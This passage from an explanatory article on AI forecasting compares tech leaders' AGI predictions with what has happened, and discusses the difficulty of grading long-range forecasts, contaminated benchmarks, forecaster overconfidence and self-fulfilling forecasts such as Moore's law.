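| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | About to miss; METR's figure is 27 hours |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 | About to miss |
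| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI, probably | January 2029 | Open |

Several of these results depend on how one reads the claim. Amodei did not say which code he meant. A simple script can produce millions of useless lines, so jessicata thought it was better to count code that large companies put into their products, and expected the share there to be below 90 percent. "Join the workforce" is even vaguer, since a single paid agent might be enough.

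The sceptics have a mixed record too. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no AI system would pass more than four of ten difficult tests by the end of 2025. But he called Schmidt's prediction that AI would succeed in mathematics "pure fantasy".

Some leaders keep pushing back their dates. A reader commenting on Todd's earlier article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, noted that nearly every year since 2015, Musk had promised fully self-driving cars within about a year. The same reader complained that in 2023 Amodei had expected something close to AGI in two to three years, and that 20 months later he was still saying the same. The range Amodei gave in 2023 ended in the summer of 2026. At Davos in January 2025, he named 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. On those figures, his date had slipped by about a year in a year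 and a half, so it was still getting closer, but more slowly than he had expected.

Todd is kinder to company leaders. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that people would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18. His rule is compatible with a poor record on deadlines. Suppose half of the promised events happen within 18 months, with the same chance each month. Then the share that happens within the first six is

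1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 21 percent

or about one in five, the same as AI Forecast Ledger's count. With only five settled claims, the match is a coincidence, but it shows how leaders can miss most of their deadlines and still describe roughly where AI is heading. The rule fails for the broadest claims, such as Musk's about AI that beats everyone at everything.

Jessicata and Todd seem to disagree about whether forecasts have been too fast or too slow, but they graded different groups of forecasters. She collected striking public claims, which tend to come from people who expect a lot from AI. Todd mostly used a panel, whose members all answer the same questions even if their forecasts are unremarkable. AI Impacts had found the same difference between public statements and surveys in much older data.

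### From test scores to AGI dates

There is no comparable record for AGI because it has not arrived. Only forecasts whose dates have passed can be graded, and all of those were too early. Forecasts of 2040 or "never" have not been tested yet, so counting failures so far would make late dates look better than they deserve.

Older forecasts about other technologies provide little guidance. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and learned little of value from it, because many were too vague to judge and even for precise ones it could be hard to find out what had happened.

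Sarma and colleagues doubt that accuracy on short-range questions carries over to forecasts of AGI. AGI lacks the published history of scores and the clear pass mark that an exam has.

Epoch AI's review supports their doubt. Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher test scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the survey. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. If the early group had given the year's results a 30 percent chance and the later group had given them 25 percent, a reader who began undecided between the two should favour the early group by only 55 to 45.

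People can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Ege Erdil gave only a 30 percent chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years. According to Epoch AI, they differ mainly in how informative they think benchmarks are about progress towards general intelligence. Another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle this disagreement.

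Test scores can rise without a matching rise in ability. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 was given exam questions with one answer option missing and guessed the missing option 57 percent of the time, possibly because it had seen the questions during training. OpenAI also funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The open problems in mathematics are much stronger evidence, because no model could have memorised proofs that did not exist.

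The results in mathematics should make readers trust late dates from the same surveys less. If researchers' forecast for one of the hardest tasks on the list was 28 years too late, their forecasts for HLMI may be too late as well. But the error for HLMI could be much smaller, because AI has advanced fastest where it can check its own answers, as in proofs and programs. An AI that beats people in 80 percent of fields could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on how hard the other 20 percent are.

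It is also unclear whether to trust AI researchers, who have little practice at forecasting, or superforecasters, who lack technical knowledge of AI. Sarma and colleagues saw no evidence for preferring either group. Todd found that the AI experts did better over the last 18 months, which now gives some reason to prefer them, but only on short-range questions.

Both kinds of forecaster should probably give wider ranges. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the result in 2027. On one question, about how well AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half of them could be right. He could therefore tell, two years before the result was known, that people were overconfident, and he found the same problem in every question.

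### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AI can also affect what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The semiconductor industry turned it into a plan, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to.

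AI forecasts may work in the same way. If investors believe that AGI will arrive by 2030, they will pay for more chips and data centres, which could bring the date forward, whereas expecting it in 50 years may lead them to spend less and delay it. A forecaster who turns out to be right may have helped cause the result, in which case their score will overstate how well they understood the technology.

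A warning can turn out wrong because it persuaded people to prevent what it described. Von Foerster's failed date of 2026 was partly such a warning, but his article was not the reason people started having smaller families. A forecaster can make a warning easier to grade by stating its conditions in advance, as Lifland and his colleagues did when they excluded a deliberate slowdown from their forecast for 2027.
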